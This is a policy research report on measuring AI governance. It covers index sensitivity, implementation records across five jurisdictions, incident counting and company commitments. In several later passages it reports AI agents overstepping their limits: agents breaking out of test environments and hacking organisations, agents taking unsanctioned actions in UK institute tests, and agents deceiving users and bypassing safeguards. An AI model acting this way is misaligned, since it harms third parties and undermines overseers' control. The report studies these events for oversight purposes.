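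None of the three assessments with the most detailed methods gives a figure for agreement between coders in its account of quality control. Adams and colleagues have coordinators, global reviewers and a central team check each country researcher's answers. The World Internet Conference had researchers verify the evidence behind its judgments. Zeng and colleagues combine several data sources. Review catches mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement, because a reviewer who has already seen the first coder's answer and reasons may be inclined to accept them.

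### Would another formula give the same rank?

A sensitivity test recalculates an index using other reasonable methods, and a rank interval reports the range of positions a country gets across those recalculations. Adams and colleagues publish both, while the methodology of Zeng and colleagues includes neither. The World Internet Conference has no country totals to test, but its tiers still depend on the conditions it chose.

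Adams and colleagues tried 47 combinations of scaling, weighting and aggregation. They base the published intervals on 15 of these, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. The intervals run from 21st to 33rd for the United States, 40th to 72nd for China, and 48th to 79th for South Africa. Across their linear models, about a third of countries move by more than ten places. Ranks at the top and bottom are much more stable than those in the middle.

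These intervals are probably too narrow. Adams and colleagues found that the geometric mean changes the ranks most, but they left it out of the intervals because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores, which they consider normal in a young policy field. This is a fair reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, but the ranks still depend on which mean is used.

They also tested a mild form of the geometric mean, which adds 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracts 50 at the end, so that a zero lowers the result less. For countries A and B in the first table, this version gives A 45.4 and B 45.0, so A ranks first again.

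The tests never vary the deduction for unacceptable uses of AI either. Without that deduction, the Netherlands and France would both be ahead of Norway, even though Norway's interval is 1 to 1.

The intervals also don't account for coding errors. Adding two points to the United States' score would raise it from 27th to 25th, and subtracting two would lower it to 31st. There is no figure for agreement between coders, so nobody knows whether an error of two points is realistic.

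The methodology describes this statistical audit as independent but doesn't say who carried it out. The index report credits Daniela Benavente, who co-wrote the methodology, with a statistical review. It would be a stronger check if an outside team repeated the work from the published data.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) is a similar outside check on another index, the Global AI Index from the media company Tortoise. The paper replaced the index's fixed weights with many possible sets and examined how often each country got each rank. The resulting rankings differed significantly from the published one. The paper also found significant correlations among the index's dimensions, so adding them up can reward the same strength more than once.

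### The same countries in different indices

A reader can also compare a country's position in several indices. *AI Family Integration Index (AFII)* (2025) reproduces a Stanford ranking of AI power for 2024, and *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports scores from the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI adoption.

| Index | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
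| Adams and colleagues, 2026 | 27th of 135 | 42nd of 135 | Responsible AI and human rights |
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, 2025 | 1st of 40 | 3rd of 40 | AI safety institutions, research and risks |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | 2nd of the 14 countries in both editions | 1st of the 14 | Governance relative to AI development |
| Stanford, 2024 | 1st | 2nd | AI research, industry and talent |
| International Monetary Fund, 2023 | 0.771 | 0.635 | Preparedness for AI adoption |

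The two countries rank near the top wherever research and industry count for a lot, and much lower where human rights count for a lot. That difference would remain if all five used the same formula.

Whether Singapore or Hungary ranks higher depends on the index. *Hungary and AI* (2025) reports that Singapore came third and Hungary 38th in Tortoise's 2023 index, and second and 42nd in the 2022 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index. In Adams and colleagues' index, Hungary is 29th and Singapore 40th. Hungary has the higher policy score there, probably in large part because binding rules earn more points and the European Union's AI Act counts as Hungarian law. But the two countries' rank intervals overlap (29 to 42 for Hungary and 38 to 51 for Singapore), so it isn't safe to conclude even from this index that Hungary is ahead.

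### Who makes the choices

Agreement among several indices on a country's position would be better evidence than a single rank, but only if different people had made them. The AGILE Index, the *Global Index for AI Safety* and the World Internet Conference assessment share Zeng Yi as a leading author. Six of the 11 people in the World Internet Conference's writing group, including Zeng, have the same names as AGILE Index authors. The three assessments use different indicators and can disagree, but they may share assumptions about what good governance looks like, so agreement among them shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

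Results from three indices don't show a simple pattern of institutions favouring their own country or their funders. Chinese public bodies fund the AGILE Index, which ranks China above the United States and describes China's policies as "more consistent and stable". But the related *Global Index for AI Safety* puts the United States and Britain ahead of China. Canada helped fund Adams and colleagues' work but came 25th in their index.

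An institution's viewpoint is easier to see in what it counts, such as AI development in the AGILE Index or mass surveillance in Adams and colleagues' index. The World Internet Conference gives countries credit for some of what companies do, and it lists many technology companies among its contributors, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. A critic of surveillance and a supporter of industrial policy could reasonably choose different indices, though none of this makes the results wrong.

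### When governments aim at the score

A published ranking gives governments a reason to adopt whatever earns points. In the AGILE Index, a national AI strategy earns 100 points on one indicator if it addresses ethics and 100 on another if it covers training. A government could earn both with a few paragraphs. Adams and colleagues give credit for frameworks that include a budget estimate or a monitoring plan, which officials can also write without doing much else. The deduction for unacceptable uses of AI creates a weaker incentive, because a country loses fewer points for each documented category than for the one before, and none for any beyond the fourth.

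These opportunities don't show that any government has exploited them. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is a documented case of what can happen. For nearly two decades, it scored business regulations on measures such as the time needed to register a company, eventually covering 190 economies. Politicians quoted their country's rank in speeches, and several governments set targets for it.

The World Bank paused its Doing Business ranking in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired, reported that staff altered China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes for the 2018 edition, under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China from 85th place to 78th. The investigators also found irregularities in Saudi Arabia's and Azerbaijan's data for the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva,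 who was the Bank's chief executive when staff changed China's data, disputed the findings about her role.

Governments could also raise their rank without interfering with the data. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years after its government made the ranking a priority. The Indian figures covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere did not count. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development argued in 2018 that changes in the Bank's method, rather than reforms, explained India's improvement up to then.

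AI indices are less exposed for now because investors and voters give them much less attention. Most index makers want their rankings to become influential, which would remove that protection.

### Do rankings do any good?

Supporters argue that indices expose gaps and push governments to close them. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) credits the AGILE Index with showing where safeguards are developing and where they aren't. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes that its index lets governments, funders and civil society see which commitments lead to protection.

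The first half of this defence is sound, because without a systematic survey nobody would know how few governments require disclosure of their own algorithms. But that finding comes from a single indicator. The index averages it with indicators such as the price of mobile phones and the share of low-carbon energy, which makes the lack of disclosure requirements harder to see.

Some evidence also supports the claim that rankings prompt reform. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that the Doing Business ranking had led governments to change their regulations, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their position. These changes may have had less effect in practice. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the ranking's estimates of how long legal procedures should take with the times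 companies reported, and found that the estimates predicted those times poorly. A government could therefore improve its score by shortening a procedure on paper while many companies waited as long as before.

There is no comparable study of AI indices. Many countries adopted AI policies between the two editions of Adams and colleagues' index, but interest in AI was surging worldwide at the time, and the European Union's AI Act accounts for most of the new binding rules. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, warns in another foreword to the report that pressure for real protection can fade once nearly every government has a framework. An index that rewards governments for having frameworks could weaken that pressure further.

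Business Ready, which the World Bank first published in 2024 to replace Doing Business, suggests a better format. It adds surveys of companies to experts' accounts of the law. It scores regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice separately, and has no overall ranking. An AI safety index could likewise publish separate scores for policy effort, implementation and results side by side, each with an uncertainty interval and the evidence behind it.

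## Have governments carried out the policies they adopted?

Scoring implementation separately requires its own evidence, most of which governments produce in the course of their work. An observer can check whether public bodies met their legal deadlines, filled their posts, issued guidance, opened investigations and imposed penalties, though each of these measures can be misleading.

Deadlines are the easiest part of implementation to check, because a law usually names the task, the date and the body responsible. If a government has missed a deadline and still hasn't finished the task, observers should record the delay as a minimum, such as "at least ten months late", because it is still growing. Legislators can also move a deadline before anyone misses it, so observers should record both the original date and the new one.

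The number of filled posts shows whether anyone is available to use a legal power. These posts are harder to count when a government gives AI duties to an existing body, such as a telecommunications regulator, because many of its staff never work on AI. For guidance, the useful figure is the time between its publication and the start of the duty it explains. Companies need guidance early enough to prepare, and if it comes late they have to guess what the duty requires.

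Investigations go through stages, from an informal question to a binding request for information, formal proceedings and a decision. Newspapers may call any of these stages an investigation. Penalties are the clearest evidence that an authority has used its powers, but they come last, if at all. A country that has issued no fines may have companies that comply, an inactive regulator or a law that doesn't yet allow fines.

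### Evidence from 135 countries

Adams and colleagues have the broadest evidence on implementation. They found some implementation in 55% of cases where a country had an active framework on a policy topic. In the Global South, their term for developing economies, the rate was 45%. Each case is one country paired with one of 17 topics, so a national strategy that covers eight topics counts as eight cases. Developed and developing countries have roughly similar numbers of cases, which implies a rate of about two thirds in developed countries.

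Each country's researcher decides whether a framework has been implemented by looking for government-led action on the same topic. An implementation gap exists only if the researcher finds none, so a single training workshop closes the gap just as a new regulator with inspectors does.

They recorded 691 implementation activities in the 104 countries with an active framework, and most were closer to the workshop. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. The 55% is therefore a high estimate of how often governments enforce their policies. It could be too low for how often they do anything to carry them out, because researchers can miss activities that a government never publicised.

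Implementation is below average on some topics. Of the 55 countries with a framework on children's rights and AI, 27 had evidence of implementation, as did 24 of the 55 with a framework on gender equality. Only 15 countries had both a policy on how government buys AI and an initiative to carry it out. Brazil was one of them, and five of its agencies built an online platform to help officials buy AI systems. Adams and colleagues also give Brazil credit for a public hearing on AI and jobs, which is weaker evidence of implementation because a hearing need not lead to any action.

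Governments also act without a framework. On AI literacy, 71 countries had a framework and 106 had some activity, so at least 35 countries were active without one. The 55% excludes these countries because it covers only cases with a framework.

European results need particular care. Adams and colleagues count the AI Act as a framework for EU member states but look for implementation only at national level, so the work of the European Commission's AI Office doesn't count as implementation for any country. Their evidence also ends in September 2025, ten months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

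### Five jurisdictions since 2023

The table lists the main events in five jurisdictions up to December 2026. It includes voluntary arrangements as well as law.

| Year | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Executive Order 14110 adopted; safety institute announced | Existing regulators given responsibility for AI; safety institute begun | Negotiators agree on the AI Act | Rules on synthetic media and generative AI take effect | AI bill pending |
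| 2024 | Institute tests models before release | Institute tests models before release; government promises a law | AI Act enters into force | Regulator registers 238 generative AI services | Safety institute begun; AI Basic Act passed |
| 2025 | Order 14110 revoked; institute renamed; AI Action Plan published | Institute renamed, with a narrower mandate | Eight bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply; most member states miss the deadline for naming authorities | Regulator reports results of an enforcement campaign; labelling rules take effect | Government prepares detailed rules |
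| 2026 | Voluntary accord with six companies | Still relies on existing regulators | High-risk duties postponed; Commission gains enforcement powers and requests information; ninth ban applies | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | AI Basic Act takes effect, with a grace period for fines |

### The European Union

Some of the AI Act's duties took effect before the powers to enforce them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images, took effect in February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their own duties from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce these until 2 August 2026. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the same start date for enforcing the bans,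 18 months after they took effect.

The European Commission says that in the year before the AI Office had enforcement powers, the office collected information from providers of the most advanced models and discussed with them how to assess and reduce severe risks. These talks count as implementation, even though the office couldn't yet fine anyone. The Commission also says that most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice and are implementing it. This is weaker evidence because the Commission is responsible for making the policy work.

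Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The AI Office first used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers that the Commission hasn't publicly named about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

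More than 30 companies therefore had no such summary a year after the duty began. Some may still be within the law, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The case of OpenAI and Anthropic shows why an observer should record what stage an investigation has reached. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked them for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

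In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A coder who relied on the October headline would have recorded formal proceedings at least seven weeks too early.

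It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, and the Act exempts some research activities. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission drops the matter, the reason could be a gap in the law rather than unwillingness to enforce it.

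### Europe's missing authorities

Enforcement also depends on the member states, many of which are late in designating the authorities responsible for it. Each had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

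By the Future of Life Institute's count, nine countries had designated both authorities as of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had designated neither. All 27 had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, which was probably easier because governments could list existing institutions.

The 12 countries with partial progress are in very different positions, and an index that gave each of them half marks would hide this. Spain had set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023 and designated it as a market surveillance authority, but its notifying authority was still a proposal. Germany's cabinet had approved a bill that parliament had yet to pass. In Latvia, a ministry had published a report suggesting which bodies could do the work.

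Politico later counted 16 EU countries that were behind on implementing the EU's AI law in November 2026, according to 72news.ru's Russian-language article *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Six had chosen no authority, and ten had made only preliminary decisions. In June, 18 countries had been behind, so two appear to have caught up.

However, the two counts differ on individual countries. Politico lists Hungary among the six with no authority, but the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 decree that appointed both of Hungary's authorities. Estonia isn't among Politico's six, although the Future of Life Institute found no appointments there in June. The apparent improvement may therefore be due to different definitions. An observer could settle most of these cases by reading the national decrees.

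In ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, said that the decisions could come at the start of the next parliamentary term and attributed part of the delay to the EU's revision of its AI legislation. The revision can't explain why Estonia missed the original deadline in August 2025, because the Commission didn't propose it until November 2025. Pakosta also argued for a single EU supervisor, which would spare small countries from building their own expertise.

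The Commission has criticised Estonia's delay, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start formal proceedings against the late countries. An observer should record such proceedings separately from enforcement against companies, because they would be evidence that the Commission is pressing governments to implement the Act, but not that anyone is inspecting AI systems.

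### Staff, postponement and a new ban

It is also uncertain whether the AI Office has enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, it joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and build the capacity to check companies' claims. According to the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

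The office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-led the programme behind the World Internet Conference assessment. The panel adds expertise but doesn't replace permanent staff who can follow up on a company's answers month after month. The number of filled posts would be better evidence of capacity than the panel's size or a projection for 2030.

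The EU has also postponed some of the Act's main duties. The rules for high-risk AI systems such as those that score exams or screen job applicants were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Supporters of the delay can argue that companies can't comply properly before the technical standards are ready. The Lawfare article notes that the Commission's original proposal tied the new dates to the readiness of standards. But people affected by these systems will wait at least 16 months longer for protection. A measure of deadlines met would miss this delay if it used only the new dates.

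The same amendment added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, so a search limited to enforcement of the AI Act would miss these requests. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

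It has started earlier on a template for fundamental rights assessments, which some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Uuk reports that a draft was open for comment in November 2026, more than a year before the duty applies. The draft would have been late if the duty had not been postponed.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year before imposing fines. It said it would investigate companies during this period only in exceptional cases, such as a fatal accident or a human rights violation.

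If there are no fines and few investigations in 2026, that would therefore be what the government planned, and it wouldn't show whether companies are complying. A grace period gives companies time to learn about their duties and gives officials time to answer questions and correct unclear guidance. It also lets companies know that they can break most of the rules for a year with little penalty.

An observer could record the law as in force from January 2026 and add a separate date for the start of penalties. The next useful evidence will be whether the ministry ends the grace period in 2027 or extends it. Until then, the best measures are the guidance the ministry has issued, the number of companies it has advised and the number of staff it has assigned to the law.

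Even after the grace period, counts of Korean and European fines will be hard to compare because the maximum fines differ so much. The Korean maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching the duties for general-purpose models. A Korean fine could still matter to a large company if it came with an order to change a product or damaged the company's reputation.

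South Korea also opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, more than a year before the Act took effect. The institute can do research and test models before the grace period ends. Its work counts as implementation but should be recorded separately from enforcement of the Act.

### China

China has regulated AI mainly through separate rules for particular uses. Its rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, and those on generative AI services in August 2023. Officials issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and they took effect that September. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general provision on AI.

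The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. In June 2025, it reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI.

These numbers are good evidence that the regulator has applied its rules, but much weaker evidence about safety. The registration total doesn't show how many services the regulator refused, or what the registered ones had to change. The 3,500 products aren't broken down by type of violation, so they could be mostly tools for fraud or mostly small apps that had failed to register.

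The rules on generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so enforcement can protect the government from criticism as well as people from harmful deepfakes. Only protecting people from deepfakes would count as AI safety policy under the test described earlier, and the published totals don't separate the two.

A campaign also differs from routine supervision. A regulator can produce a very large number of cases in a few months by assigning extra staff to one problem, but the count will fall when they return to other work. Someone comparing 2025 with a year without a campaign might wrongly conclude that enforcement had collapsed. It would be better to record campaign cases separately from those a regulator handles throughout the year.

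### The United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it directed federal action on AI safety and security, civil rights, procurement and the government's use of AI. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The government announced its AI Safety Institute the following month.

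In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. The tests depended on voluntary agreements because Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to submit their models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced it within days with Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan to promote American leadership in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. Observers can check whether each action has been carried out, but they would first have to pick out the ones that concern safety.

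Most of the measures that survived the revocation of Biden's order didn't depend on it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still maintains its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Congress requested the framework in 2020, and NIST published it nine months before the order. Federal agencies also kept their powers under existing laws, and states continued to set many of the binding rules.

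In June 2025, the Commerce Department kept the safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for national security and for assessing foreign models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite the centre's 2026 work on how far Chinese systems lag behind American ones. This work shows that the centre still evaluates models, but a comparison of capabilities isn't a safety test. Observers should therefore record which kinds of tests it runs as well as how many.

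In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force wins a case against a state safety law, the federal government will have carried out its policy, but the state will be unable to enforce its own. A single implementation score for the United States would have to combine that success and that failure.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

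The accord counts as policy effort, but it is weak because it creates no legal duty. The government's role in implementing it is mainly oversight. An observer could check whether the person responsible for that oversight has staff, receives the auditors' reports and publishes anything about them. Whether the companies keep their promises is a separate question.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has acted mostly without new legislation. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own sectors. That November, it turned its frontier AI taskforce into a safety institute, which was testing unreleased models with its American counterpart a year later.

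The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues still described Britain as relying on existing sectoral regulators. A record of promises should list this commitment as unfulfilled after two years. Britain hosted the first in the series of international AI summits but, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration from the 2025 summit in Paris.

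Even without a statute, the institute hired experts and tested models, which are among the activities a law on frontier AI might require. But companies can choose what to submit and when. A published test shows that the company gave access to that model. If no test is published, the company may have refused access, or the institute may have had other priorities or kept the results confidential.

The renaming in February 2025, which came with a narrower focus on security, also affects the record of implementation. If research on bias stopped because it was no longer part of the mandate, that should count as a withdrawn policy, whereas stopping research on security risks for lack of staff would be a failure to implement one.

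### Comparing the five records

The clearest example of governments adopting policies faster than they carry them out is in the EU, where many member states missed a legal deadline by more than a year. South Korea's government announced its delay in penalties in advance, so its case is different, even though it looks similar in a table. A fair comparison would distinguish governments that are behind their own schedule from those that chose a slow one.

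Britain and the United States were testing models before release about a year after announcing their AI safety institutes, whereas the European Commission had to wait two years after the AI Act entered into force before it could demand access to a model. But both institutes depend on companies' cooperation, and new governments changed their mandates in 2025 without passing a law. The Commission's powers are harder to remove, although legislators can also weaken a statute before it applies, as they did by postponing the high-risk rules.

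A ranking of governments by number of fines would mostly reflect differences in their laws. By December 2026, the European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, and the Korean ministry had suspended its own power to impose fines. Britain had no AI statute under which to fine a developer, and the American accord is voluntary. China reports far more enforcement actions than could reasonably be expected from any of the others, but many may concern content that other governments don't try to control.

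Better public records would resolve some of this uncertainty. The Commission could publish how many information requests it has sent, how many companies answered on time and what it did about the rest, without revealing trade secrets. The British and American institutes could report how many models companies submitted before release and how many they withheld. China's regulator could divide its totals by type of violation, and South Korea's ministry could report the problems it found during the grace period. Where governments don't publish such figures, it is more accurate to mark the quality of enforcement "not scorable" than to give it a low score.

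## Which observable results could show that AI has become safer?

A government can meet every deadline and fill every post without making anyone safer. Judging whether harm is falling requires evidence about AI systems and the companies that make them, such as incident records, studies of company conduct and repeated tests. Disasters that have never happened leave no such evidence, so their risk has to be assessed in a different way.

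### Counting incidents

Stanford HAI compares the two records of AI incidents that researchers mostly rely on. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes submissions from journalists, academics and others, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in each case. This process produces reliable entries, but it is slow and favours prominent cases in English-language media. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in news reports in many languages. It labels an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was only plausible. The OECD publishes an AI-generated reason for each label.

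Incident counts are rising in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and under 100 a year until 2022. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gives entry numbers that imply 101 new cases from August to October 2025. The next edition has 108 for the following three months, and the August 2026 edition has 148 for May to July. The OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in all.

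Even the total for a past year can change. According to TechRound (2026), the news site Cybernews counted 346 cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps updating earlier years, so the two may have counted on different dates. A fair comparison would count each year's cases the same length of time after the year ended.

The totals also combine different harms. Just over half of the cases Cybernews counted (179 of 346) were deepfakes. One entry on the AI Incident Database front page in September 2026 concerned a former police officer who reportedly used licence-plate readers to track a woman. The newest event in the OECD's monitor in early December was a lawsuit over training data. A strict law on frontier developers could work exactly as intended without preventing any of these. The monitor also lists New York's closure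 of 12 deepfake pornography sites, so successful enforcement can add to the count.

### How a count can double while harm falls

If AI systems cause 1,000 incidents one year and 800 the next, and a database detects 10% of them in the first year and 25% in the second, it will record 100 incidents and then 200. The recorded number doubles even though the actual number of incidents falls by a fifth.

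Detection of AI incidents can improve because journalists become more interested in AI, a database gains editors, or a law requires companies to report. A government that introduces mandatory reporting should therefore expect its incident count to rise at first, and critics may well cite the increase as proof that the law failed.

If two databases collect cases separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed:

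estimated total = (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both

For example, database A has 200 cases, database B has 300, and 60 appear in both. B found 30% of A's cases, so its 300 cases are probably about 30% of the total, which would be 1,000. This only works if being in one database doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. That is doubtful for AI incidents, because widely reported cases are likely to be in both. If this raised the overlap to 120, the estimate would fall to 500 even though the true total was still 1,000. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

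The two databases also need to use the same definition of an incident. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) would help because it gives countries 29 criteria for describing incidents. Officials could then match reports of the same event and compare the same kinds of harm across borders. The framework is non-binding, and countries can adapt it to their own laws. It can't make companies report anything, and even a perfect description of every incident wouldn't show how widely people use the systems.

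The missing usage figures matter because, as in the invented country, harm per use can fall even when the number of incidents doesn't. If incidents double while use quadruples, for example, the rate halves. An observer needs the rate to judge the systems and the total to judge the burden on society. Companies know how much people use their products, but the incident databases don't include those figures.

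The OECD's substitute is incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The share is a poor measure of safety because more coverage of product launches would lower it even if AI caused just as much harm.

A survey has a better denominator, the number of organisations surveyed. Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025, and in each year 8% of organisations reported at least one. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI describes this as an increase, but the direction is less clear because the remaining share, which presumably includes organisations with more than five incidents, fell from 28% to 21%. The survey also counts each organisation once, even if its use of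 AI has doubled.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments monitor cases of AI harm nationally. A public body with legal powers could combine compulsory reports with companies' usage data, which a database of news stories can't do.

### More danger or better detection?

Reports of AI agents acting against their users' intentions increased sharply in 2026. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, collects these reports from posts on X. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), it recorded more than 300 cases in July, nearly twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The observatory can record a case only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it. Most of these users are software developers. News that a large group of AI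 agents had hacked a software repository in July may have made people more alert to odd behaviour.

According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, the observatory also found that a growing share of cases were serious, particularly those involving deception. This share is better evidence of danger than the total, because if users had become equally more likely to post about every kind of case, the total would have risen but the share would have stayed the same. The share could also have grown because people became more likely to post about dramatic cases.

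Company disclosures raise the same problem. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had revealed six incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Wheatley (2026) covered the same announcement in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. An index that deducted points for the six incidents would reward competitors that never examine what their agents do, because they would have nothing to disclose.

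Better detection can explain why the public learned about these incidents, but not why the agents behaved as they did. To judge whether such behaviour is becoming more common, an observer needs to know how many agent runs people examined and how thoroughly.

For one case from 2026, the total number of test runs is known, so the incidents can be expressed as a rate. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one test exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

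That 8% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the institute had turned off some safeguards and allowed internet access. It also depends heavily on the choice of models, since one model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions recorded. But if the institute could safely repeat the exercise under the same conditions with later models, it would have a trend that doesn't depend on who posts on X.

Companies could do something similar with normal use by having reviewers apply the same criteria every month to a random sample of, say, 10,000 agent sessions. If they found 40 serious violations in January and 20 in June, that would be good evidence of improvement, even if public complaints had doubled. Someone outside the company would need to check the published figure, because a company could also halve its count by reviewing less carefully.

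### What companies do

Changes in company behaviour are intermediate outcomes and are easier to observe than changes in harm. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

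The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. Scores were particularly low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. This commitment has three indicators, so the other five companies must have met about eight of a possible 15 between them.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose this for security reasons, and some signatories largely don't develop models. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. The evidence is almost two years old, so the results are now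 mainly of historical interest.

The commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to track because they specified a document and a deadline. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, explaining how they would manage severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. Anyone can check whether each framework exists, when it appeared and what it covers. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Mistral both signed. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had no published framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

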